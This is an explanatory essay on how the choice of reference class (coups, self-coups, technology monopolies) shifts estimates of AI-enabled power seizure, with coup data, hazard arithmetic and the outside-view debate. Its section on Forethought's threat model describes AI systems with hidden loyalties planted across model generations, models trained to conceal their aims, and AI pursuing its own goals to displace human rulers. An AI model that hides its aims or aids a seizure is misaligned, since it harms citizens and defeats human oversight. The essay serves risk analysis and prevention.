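# How the choice of reference class changes estimates of AI-enabled power seizure

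## Base rates, reference classes and AI-enabled power seizure

AI-enabled power seizure is the use of advanced AI by a person or small group to take illegitimate control of a state, either by a coup or by removing checks on their power from within. Nobody has yet done this, so any estimate of its likelihood has to be based on something else, usually how often people have seized states before or turned a comparable advantage into lasting dominance. The estimate depends heavily on which past events one counts. Military coups, elected leaders who become autocrats and firms with a monopoly on a new technology all resemble AI-enabled power seizure in some respect, but their records imply very different probabilities.

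### Base rates and the reference class problem

A base rate is the frequency of an outcome within a set of past cases, called the reference class. Suppose a publisher wants to know whether a new novel will sell more than 15,000 copies. Before reading it, the publisher can look at a hundred comparable novels from recent years. If five of them sold more than 15,000 copies, the base rate for this reference class is 5%.

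Deciding which cases are comparable takes judgement. In *Intuitive Prediction*, the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1977) pointed out that a publisher forecasting a new book's sales could compare it with books by the same author, books on the same topic, or hardcover novels in general. The broadest class gives the best estimate of how sales vary, but its members may have too little in common with the new book. The author's earlier books are the most natural comparison, but the new one could easily sell more or fewer copies than any of them. Kahneman and Tversky thought that books on the same topic might be the best compromise in this instance, which they could not have calculated from the sales figures.

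Philosophers call this the reference class problem. The logician John Venn described it in 1866, noting that a single thing has indefinitely many properties and so belongs to indefinitely many classes, and that an outcome may be common in one class and rare in another. The problem was awkward for the twentieth-century philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who held that probabilities are frequencies, because a single event has no frequency of its own. He advised using the narrowest class with reliable statistics, but this helps little when two narrow classes give different frequencies.

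Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that giving up the idea that probabilities are frequencies does not remove the problem. Someone who treats a probability as a physical tendency must say which kind of set-up has the tendency. Someone who treats it as a degree of belief must say which evidence should fix the belief, and the competing classes return as competing evidence. Some versions of these theories avoid the problem, but Hájek thought they did so by constraining beliefs so little that it becomes unclear why probability should guide action. Hájek proposed treating conditional probability as basic. The novel then has one probability of success given that it is a hardcover novel and another given that it is by this author, and it need not have an unconditional probability as well. This removes the metaphysical puzzle, but Hájek conceded that a practical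 one remains, because the publisher still has to decide which conditional probability to act on.

Doctors face the same problem with individual patients. In *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, Devanesan (2023) accepted Hájek's argument and concluded that, under any interpretation of probability, the hard question in medicine is which objective considerations should constrain a doctor's degree of belief. According to *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025), statistical tools can reduce the problem across a large set of individual predictions but cannot solve it for any one of them. An estimate of AI-enabled power seizure is a single prediction, so these tools would not solve the problem for it.

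### The outside view and the inside view

In the 1970s Kahneman put together a team to write a high-school textbook on judgement and decision making. After about a year the members privately wrote down how long they still needed. Their answers ran from one and a half to two and a half years, but the book took another eight. Kahneman writes in *Beware the ‘inside view’* that, after collecting the estimates, he asked the team's curriculum expert, Seymour Fox, how other such teams had fared from the same stage. Fox recalled that about 40% had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. Fox knew this but had still given an estimate in line with everyone else's.

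The team had taken the inside view, which means forecasting from the details and causes of the case at hand. Fox's second answer came from the outside view, which means forecasting from the record of similar cases. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) described a strong tendency among decision makers to treat their problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past. Kahneman calls the accuracy of Fox's figures a fluke, but says the outside view will show roughly where the answer lies if the reference class is properly chosen.

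How much weight can be seen from the procedure that Kahneman and Tversky recommended for combining the two views. An editor likes a manuscript and guesses that it will sell 12,000 copies, when books of its kind average 4,000. The editor also expects to be right 80% of the time about which of two manuscripts will sell better. Guessing at random would give 50%, so Kahneman and Tversky rescale the figure to run from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect prediction): 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. The corrected forecast is

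4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800.

The worse the editor is at predicting sales, the closer the forecast should be to the class average. At a predictability of 0.1, nine-tenths of the forecast comes from the average, so switching between two rival averages moves the forecast by nine-tenths of the gap between them. The formula was made for quantities like sales and does not apply exactly to the probability of a single event. But it still seems that forecasters with little reason to trust their own insight have to rely on the reference class, so a bad choice of class hurts them most.

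Kahneman and Tversky also recognised that some problems are "essentially unique", with almost no relevant record. Their examples were the demand for nuclear energy in the year 2000 and the date of a cure for leukaemia. Changing the question sometimes helps, since the percentage overruns of two development projects may be comparable even when their costs are not. Kahneman and Tversky also warned that knowing a case well makes it look more unusual than it is. So the claim that AI has no precedent may be accurate, or it may reflect the bias that the outside view is meant to correct.

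### Hanson, Yudkowsky and reference class tennis

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson used the outside view to forecast a future transition driven by machine intelligence. His reference class was past appearances of a faster mode of growth: animal brains, humans, farming and industry. Brain size had doubled about every 34 million years, the population of human hunters every 230,000 years, the population of farmers every 860 years and the industrial economy, eventually, about every 15 years. Extrapolating from this record, Hanson expected the next mode to double the economy every week or two. He also concluded that a small group was unlikely to use the transition to take over the world. He predicted that people would object that this time was an exception, and he advised listening to them warily because inside views let people show off what they know.

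The AI theorist Yudkowsky (2010), in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, replied that anyone can pick a reference class that suits their conclusion. Another blogger had classed the expected transition with beliefs in a coming new world, whose success rate was allegedly zero. Yudkowsky could class it instead with the origin of life and the arrival of human design alongside natural evolution, and conclude that forecasts of business as usual were absurdly conservative. Whatever happened, somebody could say afterwards that it had resembled their class all along. Yudkowsky used the term “reference class tennis” for disputes in which each side answers the other's class with one of its own.

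Yudkowsky also questioned how far the evidence for the outside view extends. In one study, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it, as they reported doing with earlier essays. Earlier essays are a good guide because a new essay resembles them about as much as they resemble each other, and much the same forces produce them all. Four transitions spread over half a billion years don't resemble each other that closely, and their causes differ more. Yudkowsky preferred to reason about causes and accept weak, vague predictions.

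Hanson replied in the comments that he had engaged with Yudkowsky's causal arguments at length and was not trying to end the conversation. He described the two views as a continuum. Outside views use abstractions that are close to the surface of events and whose value is widely known, while inside views use more internal abstractions and longer chains of inference. He thought the debate should be about how reliable each abstraction is and how it has performed for others who used it. His account fits the dispute better than either label, since both men allowed causal reasoning but disagreed about how far to trust it when nobody has tested it.

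A contributor to *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* (2005), a thread on the Extropy mailing list, suggested treating supposedly unprecedented events as a reference class by collecting past predictions of such events and counting how many came true. The reply was that if a reference class is not immediately obvious, one cannot make one up and call the result an outside view. The suggested method would produce a frequency, but it would group predictions by how forecasters described the events, and events described in the same terms may have no causes in common.

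Armstrong (2017), in *The Outside View isn't magic*, thought that such disputes end once somebody can explain the pattern. For example, schools that governments reward for test scores find ways to raise scores without teaching better. Anyone who understands why can also predict that the pattern will fail when nobody who controls the measure has a reason to distort it. Armstrong doubted that Hanson's transitions had a shared explanation, since there were so few of them and each had plausible local causes, but a commenter objected that changes in how innovations spread might link several of them. Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo "Outside View"*, complained that people now use "outside view" for much more than reference class forecasting, which gives the other methods credibility they have not earned.

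### What an AI-enabled seizure would involve

The fullest inside view of the subject is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), written by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought. They consider AI systems that surpass top human experts in the skills that matter for taking power, such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking, and that can also control robots to do physical work. They think heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects are the most likely to attempt a seizure. They identify three risk factors.

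One way AI could enable a power seizure is by being openly loyal to a single leader. Even dictators now depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, who can refuse orders. If AI systems take over their jobs and obey one person, that check disappears. This could happen without anyone planning a coup at the outset. During a crisis in which everyone wants military robots deployed quickly, a head of state who is formally commander-in-chief might press for robots that follow his orders. The designers might never settle what the robots should do when an order is illegal.

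An AI system could also have a secret loyalty, appearing to serve an institution while working for someone else, as a human spy does. Forethought considers company executives the most likely to arrange this. Once AI does most AI research, an executive could instruct one generation of systems to build the hidden loyalty into the next, and so on until a compromised system reaches the armed forces. Researchers have already trained models to conceal their aims, although in April 2025 Forethought judged that deception basic and easy to detect. Detection methods will improve too, but outside auditors may have weaker AI than the company they are auditing.

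The remaining factor is exclusive access to powerful capabilities, which could matter even if no army or ministry had deployed AI. Rising costs, faster progress at the leading project or a government decision to centralise development could leave very few projects at the frontier. Within a project, executives or officials might keep the strongest systems to themselves, and they might need few human researchers once AI can develop AI. They could then use those systems to design weapons, break into military networks or plan a political campaign. The factors also reinforce each other, because exclusive access to the best research systems would make a secret loyalty easier to plant and harder for others to find.

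Some of the resulting paths to power are new, as when a conspirator could command, hack or secretly build an automated army. Others are familiar but AI-assisted, including ordinary coups and the gradual erosion of democratic checks. An attacker would not always need to control the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces did not intervene.

### The candidate classes

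Each of the main candidate reference classes matches a different aspect of AI-enabled power seizure. Coups in all states, meaning illegal and overt attempts by the military or other state elites to unseat the sitting executive, are the most direct match. Coups in rich democracies narrow this class to states more like the United States, where much of frontier AI development takes place. Elected leaders who dismantle the checks on their power, often legally, resemble a president who fills the government with loyal AI. Bids for hegemony, in which one state tries to dominate all the others in its international system, and conquests by small groups show how often an advantage in power has let a few rule over many. Monopolies on powerful technologies are relevant to whether one AI project could keep a long lead and turn it into political control.

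For an ordinary event, the choice among such classes would matter less, because some of them would contain close matches. Here, no past case includes the feature that causes the concern. Forethought attributes the rarity of coups in mature democracies to soldiers who stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same. The record of rich democracies, for example, is reassuring if courts, elections and public opinion would prevent coups without human soldiers. If the low coup rate depends mostly on the soldiers, military automation could remove that safeguard. Counting more coups will not show which explanation is right, because every army in the record had human soldiers.

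Forecasters of AI-enabled power seizure also can't count on learning from their mistakes. A publisher who predicts a novel's sales from the wrong reference class finds out when the sales figures arrive, and can choose a better class for the next book. Forethought thinks the leaders of an AI-enabled coup might stay in power indefinitely, in which case the first clear evidence that an estimate was too low would come too late to be useful.

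## Define the event, the unit and the denominator

A forecaster can correctly derive a probability of 2%, 46%, 50% or 96% from the same reference class, a single list of past coups, depending on the question being asked. Some of the disagreement about AI-enabled power seizure probably also arises because forecasters are answering different questions. Before choosing a class, a forecaster has to decide what counts as a seizure, whether failed attempts count, which states are at risk and for how long, and whether to include seizures that would have happened without AI.

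### Deciding what to count

A seizure could be defined simply as a leader losing office. Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, counted a coup as successful if the perpetrators held power for seven days, a cut-off they called "somewhat arbitrary". By that standard, Mauritania's 2005 coup succeeded, although it led to elections in which the coup leaders barred members of the military from standing.

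A forecaster who cares about the end of democracy would drop some of these coups and add other events. A president who neutralises the courts and stops holding real elections ends democracy without a change of leader. Powell and Thyne leave out such self-coups, so a head of state who used a loyal robot army to stay in office would not appear in their data.

Control of the whole world is a much more demanding standard. In 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, Rose Hadshar argues that a successful power grab over one government would still fall short of extreme power concentration, because no government makes all the important decisions. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, she also described a United States that still holds elections, but where AI systems run by large technology companies help the parties pick candidates and a few oligarchs decide the important questions. A count of coups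 would exclude this scenario because nobody stages one, but a definition based on who controls the state might well include it as a seizure.

Hadshar concedes that the line between democratic backsliding and a coup by a sitting leader is blurry and political. Her test is whether a small group ends up with ultimate control of the government. This seems better than a test based on method, since citizens who can no longer remove their rulers are in much the same position however it happened.

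The remaining choices change the answer just as much. Counting failed coups as well as successful ones roughly doubles the rate, and the Cline Center's data also include thwarted conspiracies. The probability of a seizure in at least one state is far higher than in a particular state. Which state is seized also matters. Forethought thinks very rapid AI development could let the leading country dominate all others, so whoever seized that country might effectively rule the rest.

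The estimate also depends on which seizures count as AI-enabled. In a 2025 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, Tom Davidson guessed that the risk of an AI-enabled coup in the United States was about 10% over 30 years. He thought the risk of a coup would be around 2% if he ignored AI and assumed that existing political trends continued. If the 10% covers every seizure in a world with AI, then AI adds about 8 percentage points. If it covers only seizures that depend on AI, and the 2% is a separate risk, the total is nearly 12%. Counting every seizure in which somebody uses AI would not help much, since almost every conspirator will probably use it for something within a few years.

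### The standard question

Estimates from different classes are only comparable if they answer the same question. The standard question is:

What is the chance that a person or small group takes lasting, unchecked control of a given leading AI state within 30 years?

"A person or small group" excludes mass revolutions and AI systems that take power for themselves. However, human and AI takeovers can overlap. Forethought describes a case in which people stage a coup with AI systems that are secretly pursuing their own goals, and rule only until the systems displace them.

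"Takes" means the attempt succeeds. The word covers a president who removes the checks on the office, as well as a general or company executive who had no claim to that office.

Ten years is a workable threshold for "lasting" control because it is longer than two American presidential terms. Requiring permanent control would leave no past cases to count. Hadshar worries about very long-lasting regimes but is sceptical of claims about "forever", and thinks extreme power concentration would be worth preventing even if it lasted ten years or a hundred. The seizure has to happen within the 30-year period, but the ten years of control can extend beyond it.

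"Unchecked" means that no court, legislature, army or electorate can overrule or remove the rulers. Read literally, this definition may exclude every ruler in history, since even dictators have depended on other people. For past cases, the best available reading is that no institution could in practice overrule the ruler by lawful means. Historical frequencies therefore measure a somewhat weaker kind of control than AI might allow.

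"A given leading AI state" means one state at the frontier of AI development, named in advance. Forethought names the United States and, possibly in the future, China. The question is harder to apply to an autocracy because its leader may already face few checks, so "takes" has to mean removing those that remain.

Davidson was asked about a thirty-year period, which is long enough for AI to improve a great deal and for small annual risks to add up.

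The question leaves out AI because the historical classes contain no AI-enabled seizures, so they can only give a frequency for seizures of all kinds. Estimating how much AI adds to the probability means answering the question for a world with advanced AI and for a world without it, then subtracting the second answer from the first.

### Converting one kind of figure into another

Political scientists usually report the rate of an event per country-year, meaning one country observed for one year. A forecaster has to convert that rate into a probability over 30 years to answer the standard question.

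Let h be the annual hazard, the chance that the event happens in a given year if it has not happened yet. A country gets through one year with probability 1 − h, and through T years in a row with probability (1 − h)^T. The chance that the event happens at some point in T years is therefore

1 − (1 − h)^T.

When the annual risk h is small, the cumulative probability over T years is close to h × T. At 0.1% a year, the exact probability over 30 years is 2.96%, and this shortcut gives 3%. At 2% a year, the shortcut gives 60%, but the exact probability is 45%.

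The formula also works backwards. If P is the chance over T years, the constant annual hazard that would produce it is

h = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/T).

Davidson's 10% over 30 years corresponds to about 0.35% a year, and his 2% to about 0.07%.

For the whole world it is easier to start from r, the average number of events per year, which can be greater than one. If events occur independently and at a steady rate, the chance of a year with none is exp(−r), so the chance of at least one is

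1 − exp(−r).

The last step is to convert the estimate for one state into an estimate for several. If each of n states has a chance P of a seizure over the period, and the outcomes are independent, the chance of a seizure in at least one state is 1 − (1 − P)^n. For two states at 10% each, this is 19%. But the outcomes may not be independent. If the same breakthrough would lead to a seizure in both states or neither, the chance is 10%. If a seizure in one would always prevent a seizure in the other, it is 20%.

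The same arithmetic can mislead when n counts people or companies competing to control one state. Their individual chances add up because only one of them can end up in sole control, so ten companies at 1% each make a total risk of 10%. But an eleventh company would not necessarily raise the risk to 11%, because it may lower the combined chances of the other ten by more than its own 1%. Forethought thinks the risk is significantly higher with a single frontier project than with several, because rivals of similar strength can keep each other in check.

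### One dataset with many denominators

Zhu's *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts* (2024) uses an updated version of Powell and Thyne's data, with 491 coup attempts from 1950 to 2023, of which 245 succeeded. Its denominator is just over 12,000 country-years. All the figures below come from these numbers.

| Question | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does a given attempt succeed? | 245 / 491 | 50% |
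| How many attempts are there per country-year? | 491 / 12,000 | 4% |
| How many successes are there per country-year? | 245 / 12,000 | 2% |
| Does a given country have a successful coup within 30 years? | 1 − (1 − 0.0204)^30 | 46% |
| Does some country have a successful coup in a given year? | 1 − exp(−245 / 74) | 96% |

The inputs are good enough for this purpose. Twelve thousand country-years over 74 years is an average of 162 states, which is plausible for a period in which many colonies became independent. If the true total were 13,000, the 30-year figure would fall only from 46% to about 43%. Since this tally was taken, Powell has added an attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026 and announced that larger updates will bring substantial revisions.

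The assumptions behind the last two rows are less reliable than the inputs. The 96% relies on a steady worldwide rate of 3.3 successful coups a year, but Powell and Thyne recorded 12 successes in 1963, 12 in 1966, and only 12 in the eight years from 2003 to 2010. At that later rate of 1.5 a year, the chance that some country has a successful coup in a given year is 78%. A figure in the high nineties is better supported for attempts. *Count of coups by Powell and Thyne*, which documents an older version of the data, reports at least one attempt in 65 of the 66 years from 1950 to 2015.

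The 46% figure assumes that all countries face the same hazard, but Bolivia had 23 coup attempts and Argentina 20, while Mexico and South Africa had none. As a rough correction, suppose that half of all countries face twice the average hazard and the other half face none. The average hazard is still 2% a year, but now 71% of the vulnerable countries have a successful coup within 30 years and none of the others do, which makes 36% overall. Each country's risk in this example is either 71% or zero, so a forecaster needs to know which group the leading AI state belongs to.

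Even the 50% hides a lot of variation. Nine of Haiti's 13 attempts succeeded, but none of Venezuela's 13 did.

### Units other than the country-year

A country-year is a natural unit for coups because states exist continuously and a coup could happen in any year. Some other candidate classes have no natural unit, and any unit chosen for them involves an assumption about where the risk comes from.

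Counting per AI developer makes sense if the danger comes from executives who build secret loyalties into their systems. A forecaster would estimate the chance that a given developer attempts and completes a seizure, then adjust for the number of developers. This treats developers as interchangeable, although the leading developer may pose most of the risk. There are also very few developers to learn from. As of April 2025, Forethought could name only three companies that had ever led on a difficult science benchmark. None had seized a state, so the estimate needs a method that can handle a count of zero.

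If the event is a president dismantling the checks on the office, the unit could be the leader. Suppose 1% of comparable leaders do this successfully. A state that has four leaders in 30 years then faces a risk of 3.9%, and one that has eight faces 7.7%. Here the risk comes from the character and position of each new leader, so frequent turnover raises it, whereas turnover makes no difference if the unit is the country-year. The choice of unit also affects which cases dominate the record, because a country that changes its prime minister every year contributes many leaders but no more country-years than its neighbours.

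If the reference class is technologies, each invention counts as one trial. If one of ten major technologies on a list gave its owner lasting political dominance, the frequency is 10%, with no time period attached. To answer the standard question, a forecaster must multiply that frequency by the chance that AI becomes a comparably major technology within 30 years. If that chance is 70%, the answer is 7%. Adding ten more technologies that gave nobody such dominance would reduce the answer to 3.5%, and no natural rule settles how long the list should be.

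A critical period is perhaps the unit that best fits Davidson's view. In the same interview, which the Future of Life Institute recorded and The Cognitive Revolution republished, he said he expects the world to pass through a period of heightened risk. Once AI systems run much of the economy, government and military, they could maintain a balance of power so reliably that nobody could stage a coup. The dangerous years would be those when AI can already replace soldiers and officials but nobody has yet built in these protections.

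Conversions between time periods depend heavily on when the risk occurs. Suppose that AI adds 8% to the risk over 30 years. Spread evenly, that is about 0.3% a year, but if all of it falls within five years, the annual hazard in those years is about 1.7%. Timing also determines how much risk a longer period adds. A constant hazard that gives 10% over 30 years gives 19% over 60, but if the dangerous period has ended by year 30, the second 30 years add very little.

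For the same reason, we can't work out Davidson's five-year estimate from his 30-year one. A constant hazard would make it 1.7%, but Davidson gave no number when the interviewer asked him about five years. He said he would see no risk over so short a time if not for the possibility that AI automates AI research and then improves very quickly. His answer depends on when that happens, which an average annual hazard leaves out.

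### Common errors

It is easy to compare a rate per attempt with a rate per year. Someone who has read that half of all coups succeed may think that a 2% estimate is far too low, but the 50% applies only after somebody has made an attempt. Multiplying it by the 4% rate of attempts gives the 2% again. The success rate is also a poor measure of how AI would change the danger, because plotters choose when to act. In Zhu's model, they make an attempt if

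p × B > (1 − p) × C,

where p is the chance of success, B the benefit of success and C the cost of failure. If B and C are equal, plotters need odds better than even. Now suppose that AI lets them hide a failed attempt, which reduces C to a third of B. They would then act whenever p is above 25%. Attempts would become more common and a smaller share of them might succeed, even though the total number of successful seizures had risen. A forecaster who watched only the success rate would think that states had become safer.

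Another error is to treat years as independent draws. Coups cluster in time. Zhu's tally has 18 attempts in 1966, and all 23 of Bolivia's fell between 1950 and 1984. Twelve thousand country-years therefore contain much less information than 12,000 separate experiments would. Future years in a leading AI state may be even more closely linked. If a government deploys robots that obey the president personally, the risk is higher in every later year until somebody changes the robots or their command structure. The 30-year outcome might then depend mostly on one or two procurement decisions, and multiplying 30 annual chances of avoiding a seizure would misrepresent how the risk arises.

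A country under lasting, unchecked control cannot undergo another seizure of the same kind until somebody restores the checks. The denominator should exclude the years it spends under that control, because including them would make seizures look rarer than they are among countries where one could still happen. Coup data don't need this adjustment, since a general who took power last year can lose it to another general this year.

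The most serious error is to change the event being estimated partway through an argument. A forecaster might take the 2% annual rate of successful coups, convert it to 46% over 30 years, and then treat the result as the chance of permanent dictatorship. That conversion also requires the share of successful coups that lead to lasting, unchecked control. If that share were one in ten, the annual rate would be 0.2% and the 30-year figure about 6%. This estimate would still omit leaders who seize power from within, and it would still be an average over all countries.

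Two people who think they disagree about evidence may also be estimating the probability of different events. Davidson's 2% for the United States without AI refers to existing political trends, and elsewhere in the interview he discusses elected leaders in Venezuela and Hungary who weakened the checks on their power. A critic who replied that rich democracies almost never have military coups might be right without addressing most of his reason for concern.

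## Estimate from coups in all states

Coups are the obvious reference class to start with, because in each one a small group tries to take control of a state, and scholars have documented hundreds of them. The rates from their lists range from about 2% to 9% per country-year, mostly because the lists include different events.

### How Powell and Thyne built their list

By 2011 scholars had published at least 14 lists of coups, with different definitions and gaps. Powell and Thyne combined them into a file of 2,141 candidate events from 1950 to 2006. Merging overlapping records left 1,259. Of these, 377 appeared in two or more lists with the same exact date and outcome. Powell and Thyne checked the other 882 against newspaper archives and historical accounts, and could confirm only 73. Seven new cases from press searches brought the total to 457 attempts between 1950 and 2010, of which 227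 succeeded.

Most of the rejected events did not meet Powell and Thyne's definition of a coup, often because the perpetrators came from outside the state. For example, the definition excludes the fall of Uganda's Idi Amin in 1979, because the Tanzanian army removed him, but includes the 1953 overthrow of Iran's prime minister Mosaddeq, which Iranians carried out with the CIA's help. Civilians can lead a coup, as Senegal's prime minister tried to do in 1962, but they must hold a position in the state. The definition would therefore exclude a seizure of government by the head of an AI company.

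Powell and Thyne also left out plots that never led to open action, which removed 167 candidates. Newspapers miss many real plots, and governments invent others to justify repression. When Haiti arrested eight senior police officers over an alleged plot in October 2000, nobody could tell whether they would have acted. Excluding plots lowers the count of attempts but hardly affects the count of successes, since a change of ruler is hard to miss.

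Under the seven-day rule for success, a few dramatic events count as failures. Soviet hardliners, for example, deposed Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991 but held power for only three days.

Removing the 52 self-coups matters more for the standard question, which covers them. If all 52 succeeded, restoring them would raise the number of successful seizures from 227 to 279, or by 23%. Even 279 is probably too low, because most of the 14 original lists were not compiled to find self-coups.

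### What the other lists count

Later scholars have mostly confirmed Powell and Thyne's totals while disagreeing about individual cases. In *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy*, Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz (2021) dropped 34 of Powell and Thyne's coups and added 37 others. They also counted a coup as successful only if the plotters held power for ten days. They found 229 successes from 1950 to 2017, compared with 235 in Powell and Thyne's updated data.

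*Coup d'État Events, 1946-2015 Codebook* (Marshall and Marshall, 2016) sets the threshold at one month and requires a substantial change in leadership and policy. It lists 210 successful coups for the same period. Moving the threshold from a week to a month therefore seems to make little difference, although none of these scholars tested a threshold close to ten years.

The *Coup d'État Project* at the University of Illinois's Cline Center has a much longer list. Its February 2026 release has 1,161 events since 1945: 472 realised coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies. It includes self-coups and seizures by rebels as well as coups by soldiers. The attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 is listed as an unsuccessful coup, classed as both a self-coup and a coup by dissidents. The wider range of perpetrators explains much of why this list has more successful coups than others. Albrecht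 and colleagues found 227 successful military coups in an early release covering 1946 to 2005, close to the totals on other lists.

The Cline Center's total also depends on how thoroughly its researchers search. Its last two annual updates added 161 events, but the center says 66 of those came from candidates that Powell and Thyne had discarded and 47 from a rival dataset. Anyone who compared the 2024 and 2026 totals without reading the version notes might think there had been a large wave of new coups.

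*The Varieties of Coups D'état* (Chin, Carter and Wright, 2021) presents that rival dataset, Colpus, which separates two kinds of coup that other lists combine. A regime change coup significantly alters the group that rules, while a leader reshuffling coup replaces the leader but keeps the ruling group in place. In May 2021, for example, Assimi Goïta overthrew a transitional government in Mali that he had helped set up after his own coup nine months earlier. Such a coup may do little to change who can check the ruler. The *Historical Dictionary of Modern Coups d'État*, a reference book based on Colpus, covers more than 582 attempts of both kinds in 108 countries over 75 years, or about 5% per country-year.

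The table converts the main counts into rates. The denominators are approximate because they extend Zhu's total of 12,000 country-years by assuming about 195 states in recent years and 70 in the late 1940s.

| What counts | Period | Events | Rate per country-year | Chance within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successes lasting a month (Marshall and Marshall) | 1950–2017 | 210 | 1.9% | 45% |
| Successes lasting ten days (Albrecht and colleagues) | 1950–2017 | 229 | 2.1% | 47% |
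| Successes lasting a week (Powell and Thyne) | 1950–2017 | 235 | 2.2% | 48% |
| Successes lasting a week, plus 52 self-coups | 1950–2010 | 279 | 2.9% | 59% |
| Realised coups by any perpetrator (Cline Center) | 1945–2025 | 472 | 3.7% | 68% |
| All coup events, including conspiracies (Cline Center) | 1945–2025 | 1,161 | 9.1% | 94% |

Colpus has no row for regime change coups because that estimate requires knowing what share of successful coups changed the regime. If half did, a rate of 2.2% would fall to 1.1%, and the 30-year probability would fall to 28%.

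The last row measures something different from the others, since most of the events it counts left the government in place. Across the other rows, the choice of list changes the annual rate by a factor of about two. A forecaster who wants to count self-coups but not rebel victories should probably use a rate near 3%, while one estimating only the removal of a leader by insiders should stay near 2%.

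### The decline and the partial return

In the 1970s there were around a dozen coup attempts a year, and about half succeeded, according to the Institute for Advanced Study's *Are Military Coups Going Out of Style?*. After 2010 there were four or five attempts a year. The number of states had also grown, so the risk to an average country fell even faster than the number of attempts.

Africa has had more coups than any other region, and its record shows both the decline and the recent rise. VOA's *Coups in Africa* (2023) breaks down Powell and Thyne's data by decade:

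| Period | Attempts in Africa | Successes | Attempts per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–1959 | 6 | 3 | 0.6 |
| 1960–1969 | 41 | 25 | 4.1 |
| 1970–1979 | 42 | 18 | 4.2 |
| 1980–1989 | 39 | 22 | 3.9 |
| 1990–1999 | 39 | 16 | 3.9 |
| 2000–2009 | 22 | 8 | 2.2 |
| 2010–2019 | 17 | 8 | 1.7 |
| 2020–October 2023 | 14 | 9 | 3.7 |

The figure for the 1950s is low mainly because most of the continent was under colonial rule and had no independent governments to overthrow. Powell attributes some of the later decline to the end of the Cold War, when foreign governments became less willing to recognise whoever held the capital.

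The rise since 2020 has slowed but not ended. Intelpoint's *While Sudan records the highest coup attempts in Africa (18)* counts 226 attempts in Africa by the end of 2025, six more than VOA reported in October 2023. An elite military unit took power in Madagascar in October 2025, and soldiers took power in Guinea-Bissau the next month. In Niger, loyal forces defeated an attempt on 29 August 2026. This brings the number of African attempts since the start of 2020 to about 21, or three a year.

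Adding Myanmar's 2021 coup to the 11 in Africa gives 12 successful coups worldwide between January 2020 and August 2026. The count depends on the source. allAfrica's *Mali* (2026) lists seven African takeovers since 2020, leaving out Chad, Madagascar, Guinea-Bissau and Goïta's second coup.

Scholars also disagree about whether plotters have become more successful. VOA concluded from Powell and Thyne's data that coups had become rarer but more effective. Using Marshall and Marshall's list, Pew Research Center (2017) found that the success rate had fallen from well over half between 1946 and 1969 to only a quarter of the 24 attempts since 2010. This is partly because the lists classify some events differently. When mass protests and military pressure ended the rule of Hosni Mubarak in Egypt in 2011 and Blaise Compaoré in Burkina Faso in 2014, Marshall and Marshall recorded forced resignations,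 while VOA's list counts both as coups.

### How the start year changes the rate

Starting in 1950 includes the peak in coups, and the 245 successful coups up to 2023 give a country a 2% chance of one per year and 46% over 30 years. Starting in 2003 leaves about 30 successful coups in roughly 4,100 country-years, which lowers the chance to 0.7% per year and 20% over 30 years. The count of 30 is approximate because it comes from comparing two editions of the data, and Powell and Thyne may have revised earlier years in between.

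Data from 2020 onward give 0.9% a year, or 24% over 30 years. This window is too short to rely on, and anyone who chooses it because coups had just become more common will overestimate the long-run rate. Using only the years from 1950 to 2002 overestimates it by more, giving 56% over 30 years.

For a forecast of the next few decades, the period since 2003 seems a better guide than the older record, because the conditions of the 1960s have gone. Dozens of new states with weak institutions will not appear again, and the superpowers no longer compete for clients in the same way. But international conditions could change again within 30 years, so the older record is still a reason not to treat the low rate since 2003 as permanent. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, partly blamed the coups of 2021 on divisions between the major powers, which had kept the Security Council from responding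 strongly.

### How well the class fits

The main advantage of this class is its large number of real seizures. If coups were independent, random variation with 245 successes would make the long-run rate uncertain by only about 13% in either direction. Coups cluster, so the true uncertainty is larger, but forecasters still know much more about this rate than about the rates for classes with a handful of cases. These coups also resemble the seizures being forecast, because small groups took control of governments against the wishes of people who were supposed to be able to stop them.

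Many coup perpetrators resemble the people Forethought worries about. Albrecht and colleagues attributed 191 of their 477 coups to officers within the political elite, such as defence ministers and members of ruling councils, and found that these were much more likely to succeed than coups by officers outside it. A general or head of state with privileged access to military AI would also be an insider. *Coup leaders* (Eschenauer-Engler and Herre, 2023) also found that high-ranking officers led more coups than any other group, while civilians led few.

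Most countries with recent coup attempts are a poor match for the United States. Of the 29 attempts since 2010 that the Institute for Advanced Study counted, 22 took place in countries in the bottom tier of the United Nations' Human Development Index. Niger, Mali, Chad, Guinea, Gabon and Burkina Faso each had an economy smaller than $22 billion in 2022, compared with $25 trillion for the United States. Thailand is an exception, with around twenty coups since 1932 despite fast economic growth, but its earlier coups have made later ones easier to imagine, and the United States has no such history.

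Some of the causes are also specific to these countries. The political scientist Salah Ben Hammou argues in allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026) that unwinnable insurgencies turn soldiers against the officers who took power promising to defeat them. In 2025, soldiers at the Nigerien garrison of Termit mutinied over supply shortages and detained the senior officers who came to negotiate. Frontline soldiers then took part in the 2026 coup attempt. This cause probably wouldn't apply to a state with a leading AI industry, though such a state could face a coup for many other reasons.

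Niger also shows that some coups target governments that are already autocratic. The general whom soldiers tried to remove in 2026 had overthrown an elected president three years earlier and had since dissolved the political parties. If the soldiers had succeeded, one military ruler might have replaced another. Albrecht and colleagues found that coups by elite officers in autocracies usually preserve autocratic rule. Such coups are weak evidence of how easily someone could remove working courts and elections.

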